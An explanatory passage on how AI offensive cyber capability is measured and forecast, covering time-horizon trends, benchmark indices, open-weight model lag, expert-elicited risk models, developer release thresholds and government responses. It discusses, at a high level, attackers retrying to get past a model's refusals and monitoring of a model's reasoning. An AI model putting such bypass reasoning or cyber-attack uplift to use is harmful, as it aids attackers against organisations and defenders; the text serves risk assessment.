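The token budget matters as much as the human times. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised its budget from two million to ten million tokens. That is 1.76 doublings, which would take ten months at a doubling time of 5.7 months. Anyone who compares horizons measured with different budgets could easily mistake the effect of a larger budget for progress in the models.

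A fixed token budget can also make the doubling time look longer than it is. If recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens on short tasks, as they do on AISI's ranges, the budget understates the newest models' abilities most. Lyptus's researchers likewise think they are underestimating the rate of progress.

### AISI's revision from 8 to 4.7 months

AISI calculates horizons from its private suite of narrow tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon.

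In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. AISI gives no starting date for the earlier estimate, so part of the revision may come from a different choice of period. In Lyptus's data, starting the trend in 2024 shortens the doubling time from 9.8 to 5.7 months.

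The revision has large consequences for a projection. AISI's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. After a year of growth, the horizon would be

- 16 × 2^(12/8) = 45 minutes with a doubling time of 8 months
- 16 × 2^(12/4.7) = 94 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months.

After two years, the two projections would be about two hours and nine hours.

The shorter doubling time doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period. This supports the shorter estimate because METR uses different tasks, though both organisations test many of the same models.

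Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could no longer measure by how much. Fitting a logistic curve requires some failures to show where success starts to fall. If a model completes every task, a longer horizon always fits the data better, so the estimate has no finite value. Mythos Preview came close to this because it solved all of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt.

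AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because without it the newest models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a horizon. But with the limit, a model that could finish a 12-hour task using five million tokens counts as failing it, so the horizon partly reflects how efficiently a model uses tokens.

The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but timing humans on them is expensive. Timing five experts on one 40-hour task would take 200 hours of skilled work, and some might not finish. AISI already has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

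AISI couldn't tell in May whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. GPT-6 Astra has since saturated ExploitBench and solved AISI's hardest range, which suggests a faster trend. But neither test measures a time horizon, so these results don't give a new doubling time.

### Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks

Epoch AI measures progress without human times. Its Cyber-ECI, a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, works out the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of the models that took it. The basic model behind the general index is

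score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a shows how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Software estimates all these values together from the available scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of them overlap.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a = 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 2. A model with a capability of 1 would score 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. If one developer publishes only the first score and another only the second, the index can still show that their models are equally capable.

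Epoch AI used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. The benchmarks include AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, Cybench, CyberGym, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and private tests from OpenAI, Irregular and the security company XBOW. Only Microsoft's CTI-REALM explicitly tests defence, by having a model turn reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. Where some of a benchmark's tasks appeared to be unsolvable, Epoch adjusted the scores for the achievable maximum.

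Some scores are averages over single attempts, while others count the best of 8, 12 or 16. This would distort a plain average, but the index can treat a benchmark with generous scoring as an easier one. The approach works only if every model gets the same number of attempts on a given benchmark. Epoch also separates results from before and after OpenAI redesigned its CTF test.

To express a model's lead in months, one divides its distance above the trend line by the line's slope:

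months ahead = (C − C_trend) / growth in C per month.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were probably above the trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is very uncertain.

Much of that lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Mythos Preview had nearly saturated Cybench and CyberGym, so even a much better model could have scored only slightly higher on them. Without the two new exploitation benchmarks, the lead would probably have looked smaller. But Epoch had to leave out Mythos Preview's result on the Cooling Tower range because AISI had not published an average score. No other model had completed that range, so including the result might have increased the lead.

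A seven-month lead means a model on the old trend would match Mythos Preview around November 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by September. The comparison covers only one benchmark, and the two tests may have used different settings, but it again suggests that progress has outpaced the old trend.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures the lag of open-weight models by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their release dates. It put the lag at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The table shows some individual comparisons:

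| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GLM-5 | Lyptus's time horizon | not named | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
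| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new AISI ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

The July estimate of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones. It did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not among the best closed models for cyber. AISI considers its ranges weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck on a range lacks a particular cyber skill or the ability to plan over a long attack.

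CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. The agreement between two governments' tests makes the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 more credible. CAISI still judged the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An early sign that they might not came that month, when Kimi K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench in AISI's joint test with CAISI. Mythos Preview had completed exploits on the benchmark by May.

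By the end of the year, the performance gap had closed on another kind of test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than its earlier ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5 came out. The November date matters more for misuse, because until then Moonshot could control access to the model. AISI concluded that the time lag had broadly held, while the skill available to anyone who downloads a model had increased.

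*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the first range in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. The 95% Wilson intervals for the true success rates are 11% to 60% for Kimi and 6% to 51% for Mythos 5. Kimi also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to do. These results show that Kimi can carry out such attacks, but there were too few attempts to tell which model is better.

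Neither model completed Zero Energy, which both Astra models had solved. GPT-6 Astra dates from September 2026, so if the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. Martin quotes a similar forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

A steady lag in months can hide a growing difference in ability. If horizons double every T months, a lag of L months means that the best closed model's horizon is longer by a factor of

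2^(L/T).

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would correspond to a factor of 2.5 to 5, so each open-weight model would be further behind the closed models available when it came out.

### Checking forecasts against results

A forecast from February 2025 gives the clearest test because it named a benchmark and a date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores on Cybench for January 2026. They used a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Their method had two steps:

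- Predict the best models' rating z from release date d: z = c × d + k.
- Predict the benchmark score y from the rating: y = σ(e × z + f).

The S-shaped curve in the second step keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100%. To choose a method, the team used data on older models to predict newer models' scores on six general benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points with Elo ratings, compared with 12.5 when the team predicted scores directly from release dates. A rating based on several benchmarks did slightly better than Elo, at 8.2, but the team lacked the necessary scores for many leading models.

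The forecast scores on Cybench were 55% for a simple agent and 66% for the best agents. The forecast for the simple agent was based on runs of 17 models, each limited to 50 messages and two million tokens per attempt. The forecast for the best agents also used the best public results.

Both forecasts were too low. CAISI measured 73.5% for GPT-5, which was released five months before the target date. According to Peters, Anthropic reported about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 16 points above the higher forecast, a much larger error than was typical in the earlier checks.

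The size of the miss is uncertain. Anthropic used only a subset of Cybench's tasks, which may have been easier or harder than the full set. GPT-5 also found some of the flags online, which may have raised its score. But these problems probably don't explain the whole miss, since newer models later saturated the benchmark.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it left out inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. Reasoning models use much more of it than earlier models. Little public work had also been done on getting the best performance out of agents on Cybench, which helps explain why the forecasts for simple and advanced agents were only 11 points apart.

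AISI's estimates of eight-month and 4.7-month doubling times and Lyptus's trends all turned out too slow, either for the models that followed or for the newest ones in the data. Random errors should sometimes have been too fast, so this pattern suggests a systematic bias. For example, at a doubling time of 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon from September 2025 would have reached eight hours in August 2027. Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's tasks of that length in spring 2026, more than a year earlier. This comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time and AISI has only six such tasks.

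### What breaks extrapolation

The simplest explanation for these misses is that the causes of progress changed. A line fitted to models from before late 2024 can't include the effect of reasoning models, and a line fitted to later models extends their rapid early gains into the future. Researchers can see such a change clearly only after several more models come out. The next change could slow progress, so past errors don't justify assuming an even faster trend.

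Equal steps on a time scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

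If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, part of the rapid growth from short horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes is in the flat part of the curve, so horizons could have grown quickly from there at first and then more slowly. Nguyen and Fithian did not test AISI's tasks, so the curve for cyber skills may be flat at different lengths or not at all. The results for Mythos Preview show no sign of a slowdown at longer lengths.

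The choice of tasks can also change the doubling time. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days on their main tasks but only about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench problems were too short. Such an error would make older models' horizons look too short and the growth since then look too fast.

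Small errors in the doubling time also compound over a long projection. Starting from a 16-minute horizon, AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months gives a horizon of 7 to 15 hours after two years. The range covers only the effect of leaving out one model. It does not account for errors in the human times, a different token budget or a change in the trend.

Forecasts of benchmark scores have a different problem, because scores can't rise past the achievable maximum. Faulty tasks can put that maximum below 100%, and a forecaster who assumes 100% will eventually predict scores that no model can reach. Cybench is already saturated, so even a correct forecast of its 2027 scores would tell us almost nothing about models' cyber skills.

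## From scores to estimates of harm and decisions about release

Neither a benchmark score nor a time horizon measures harm. The harm from one kind of attack depends on how many groups attempt it, how often they try, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much the victim loses. The expected harm in a year is

H = N × A × P × L,

where N is the number of groups, A the attempts per group, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and L the average loss from a success.

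Benchmarks are most informative about P, but a model can change the other factors too. It can let less skilled people attack (N), save attackers time (A) or help them find more valuable data (L). Because the factors multiply, a 20% rise in each of the four would roughly double the expected harm (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

### Asking experts what a score means

No records link Cybench scores to the success of real criminals, so researchers have asked specialists to estimate the connection. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described a criminal group that breaks into a large American company through phishing emails, installs malware and steals data or money. The study covered only one step, developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding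 at that step without a language model.

The experts considered five Cybench tasks in order of first solve time. For each task, they assumed that it was the hardest one a model could reliably solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. They did not have to agree, and the researchers averaged their final estimates.

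Nine people took part, in two groups. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left halfway through, so only five answered on the harder tasks. These are the average final estimates for the first four tasks, calculated from the published answers:

| Hardest task the model solves | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% |
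| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% |

Across both groups, Murray and colleagues estimated the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that saturates Cybench.

The groups saw the same evidence but disagreed about what a capture-the-flag result means. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Members discussed the tasks only within their own group, so the results may be closer to two independent opinions than to five.

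Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles would not settle this disagreement, and they recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials.

The estimates also show that first solve time is an imperfect measure of danger. Unbreakable took people three times as long to solve as Network Tools, but Group A thought solving it would help criminals slightly less. One member considered it more tedious but less creative. Some participants also felt tempted to raise their estimate with every task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

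### From two benchmarks to a dollar figure

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI and other organisations, extended the method to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine risk models, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model divides an attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and assumes that the attack succeeds only if every step does, so P is the product of the steps' probabilities.

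The most detailed example is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. About ten criminals exploit a flaw in software that the company exposes to the internet, steal its data and encrypt its systems. Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm without useful AI:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The loss per attack is about $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 in ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

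Even the starting point, the number of groups, is very uncertain. The researchers assumed that 700 crews rent ransomware from larger gangs, then narrowed this down using rough estimates of the share with the relevant size, targets and methods. Their best estimate was 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Varying only the number of groups across that range would put the annual harm anywhere from $10 million to $410 million.

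The next step is to turn a model's score into a reference task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on 37 Cybench tasks, so it solved about 20. Cybench's online repository has 42 tasks, and Murray and colleagues assumed the model would have failed the five it had not attempted, which lowers its score to 20/42, or 48%.

They then assumed that the 20 solved tasks were the 20 with the shortest first solve times. The longest of these times was 45 minutes. The closest task below that for which they had estimates was Labyrinth Linguist, at 43 minutes, so they treated Sonnet 4.5 as able to solve every task up to Labyrinth Linguist.

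A similar procedure turned BountyBench results into a second reference task. Together, the two tasks determine the new probabilities. The table shows the best estimates without AI and the most likely values with it, for the five steps that matter most:

| Step | Benchmark used | Without AI | Leading 2025 models | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Getting in | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
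| Running malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining privileges | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data and disabling recovery | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |

When these probabilities are multiplied by those of the four remaining steps, which barely change, the overall chance of success rises from 6.4% to about 11% with 2025 models and 14% at saturation. These totals are only illustrative, because Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values this way is statistically unsound.

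Their own calculation draws 100,000 random samples from the full range of each estimate. For the 2025 models, it gives 90% ranges of 0.4% to 15% for the chance of success and $9 million to $1.7 billion for the annual harm. The upper harm estimate is about 200 times the lower one.

### Problems with the mapping

The reference task depends on which tasks the researchers asked about. Human experts saw only five Cybench tasks, and the hardest one within Sonnet 4.5's assumed range took people 11 minutes. The same score therefore corresponded to a 43-minute task in one version of the model and an 11-minute task in the other.

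The BountyBench procedure is harder to defend. The researchers ranked its tasks by difficulty, mostly with a language model. The best agent solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

The probabilities in the table also come from simulated experts. Nine human specialists gave estimates for the ransomware model, but making thousands of estimates across nine models would have taken too much of their time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the remaining estimates by playing five security specialists with different backgrounds. It sometimes predicted that a more capable language model would help attackers less, as in the small drop from 61% to 60% for running malicious code.

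On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The human experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about quantities and the hardest tasks. A higher Cybench score would not resolve two of their disagreements. The first was whether AI would bring in new ransomware groups. Some thought it would, but others answered that the main barrier is not technical, because a newcomer needs the trust of an established gang, and one gang demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. The second was whether groups would attack more often if AI saved them time, since more attacks attract more police attention.

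An expert whose estimates are far from the average should usually give a wider range, but the experts did not always do this. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

The models of 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in email fraud. Expected harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The method probably accounts for part of that fall, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so excluded some of the most harmful outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

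The risk models also leave out changes in defence, and their capability scale already stops too low. Its highest setting assumes that AI has saturated both benchmarks, which was hypothetical in 2025, but the strongest models have since saturated Cybench. The risk models give the same estimate for an AI that barely saturates Cybench and one that can also take over a hardened browser.

### Google DeepMind's question about cost

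Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework in 2025 for identifying which phases of an attack take fewer resources with AI. It does not estimate total harm. They started with incidents recorded by Google's threat intelligence teams in which attackers had tried to use AI, and sorted them into seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. The aim is to find the phases that require the most time, skill or money from attackers, and then test models on those.

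A simple calculation shows why the choice of phase matters. If a phase accounts for a share s of an attack's cost and AI makes it r times cheaper, the new cost is

1 − s × (1 − 1/r)

of the old one. Making a phase ten times cheaper cuts the total by 45% if the phase accounts for half the cost, but by only 4.5% if it accounts for a twentieth. A large gain on a benchmark can therefore make little difference to an attacker whose main costs lie elsewhere.

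This approach helps interpret the uneven results of recent models. GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at exploitation but hardly better at evasion. It should therefore make the biggest difference to attackers who lack exploits and face little monitoring, and a smaller one to those whose main problem is staying hidden.

The framework needs less guesswork than a dollar estimate, but to estimate harm from a lower attack cost, someone still has to judge how many more attacks it would cause. Murray and colleagues used the seven types as a starting point for their own scenarios but found the types incomplete, since phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack.

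### How developers set thresholds

AI developers decide how to release a model by comparing it with thresholds in their safety frameworks. Crossing one triggers stronger safeguards or limits on release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of its members, which are AI developers themselves. Most describe a capability, because companies find capabilities easier to measure than risk. The comparison dates from February 2026, before Mythos Preview and Astra:

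| Developer | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Greatly strengthen or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Take over a well-protected company network automatically, exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them, or enable widespread economic damage through fraud |

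Anthropic gives examples of what it means: finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Benchmarks can test fairly directly whether a model can find new exploit chains, but few measure stealth, which the intrusions depend on.

Google DeepMind's threshold is further from what benchmarks measure. To show that a model adds "expected harm at severe scale", the company needs some estimate of attackers, attempts and losses as well as skill. The threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but two evaluators with the same test results could more easily disagree about whether a model meets it.

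Neither wording includes a score. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help, and that they have no agreed standard for a well-defended target. Most thresholds focus on help for unskilled attackers. The frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled groups, although those groups could do the most damage.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

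OpenAI's framework has two main levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

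On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. The evidence came from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning in all agentic uses, including training.

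The company therefore acted before it was sure. This makes sense if the possible harm is large compared with the cost of waiting. If p is the probability that a model is Critical, precautions are worthwhile when

p × harm they would prevent > cost of the precautions.

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of acting to prevent it, a probability of harm above 1% is enough to justify acting. A company can therefore have reason to act after an inconclusive test, and might act too late if it waits for proof.

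On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It cited Astra's ExploitBench results and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. This is strong evidence that Astra can develop zero-day exploits for hardened software without guidance, but weaker evidence that it can do so for "many" critical systems, since the expert-led attacks that OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system. AISI's results on Zero Energy are relevant to the second condition, but they came three months after the decision.

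OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned a restricted release. Ordinary users would get Astra with its safeguards on. A small group of testers would get access for advanced security work, followed by defenders in a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some legitimate work at first.

The decision to release therefore depended on a second set of tests, which measured the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards reduce harm by making it less likely that attackers can use the model's skills. If a share a of attackers gets full access, the average chance of success is

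P = a × P(with the model) + (1 − a) × P(without it).

With a refusal rate of 91.5%, a can be higher than 8.5% because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 83% of the time. Monitoring accounts therefore matters because it can stop someone who keeps trying. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

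It also matters how much an attacker gains by getting past the safeguards. Axios reported in July that Anthropic was developing a standard test with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The test would measure both whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed and what the consequences would be.

### How governments have used the results

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI changes the risk for all organisations. FromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the agency considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. The NCSC wanted organisations to act faster on its existing advice. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the advice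 includes exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

The advice on internet exposure goes beyond what the test measured, because the models effectively started inside the network. The advice is still reasonable, because keeping intruders out becomes more important if an intruder can take over a well-secured network in a day.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals fundamentally. In the formula for expected harm, this mainly means more attempts by the same kinds of attacker. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. Benchmarks cannot confirm this forecast because it is about real attacks.

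The United States planned a less public approach. Federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process. Axios reported on it in July, before the deadline, so its report can't confirm that they met it. AI companies were then objecting to the government's existing tests, which Axios called largely ad hoc. A classified process can use realistic targets without helping attackers or contaminating training data. But companies outside the process can't use its results to decide what to fix, as British organisations could with AISI's report.

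### Whether higher scores lead to more attacks

So far, attacks have not risen in step with scores. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in July that tests were still very far from showing whether a model could "in a real environment, do something dangerous". His company sells realistic attack testing, so it benefits from this view. AISI's harder range has since addressed part of the criticism, but that range had no defenders.

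The gap could have several causes. Developers have restricted their strongest models, and many attackers may not yet know how to use the others. Some attackers are limited by things other than technical skill, as the experts on ransomware argued. The figures may also be incomplete, because victims often keep attacks secret and can't report those they haven't noticed. The lack of a visible rise is therefore evidence against the highest estimates of harm, but only weak evidence that the danger is small.

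Real harm may also require less skill than the hardest benchmarks test. Martin notes that when AI models reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A model that fails every exploitation benchmark could still break into systems this way at scale.

The main reply to the objection is that defenders need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. By the time attacks rise, it is too late to replace old equipment or redesign a network. Capability tests can give an earlier warning, and the useful warning time is

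time until attackers have the capability − time defenders need to prepare.

This time can be short. The current lag suggests that an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, only one to five months after AISI published its Zero Energy results. Murray and colleagues cite a 2023 British government estimate that 10% of devices may still lack a fix four months after the fix is released. On that schedule, many of those devices would still be exposed when the capability became freely available.

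Defenders may also be slower to benefit from AI. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official whom Martin quotes, argues that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can.

The reply is convincing for measures that are useful anyway, such as installing fixes faster, because they have relatively small downsides if the predicted attacks never come. It is less convincing for decisions with larger downsides, such as withholding a model from defenders who could use it to find flaws in their own systems. Those decisions depend on how much harm the model would add, and current estimates of that harm vary by a factor of hundreds.
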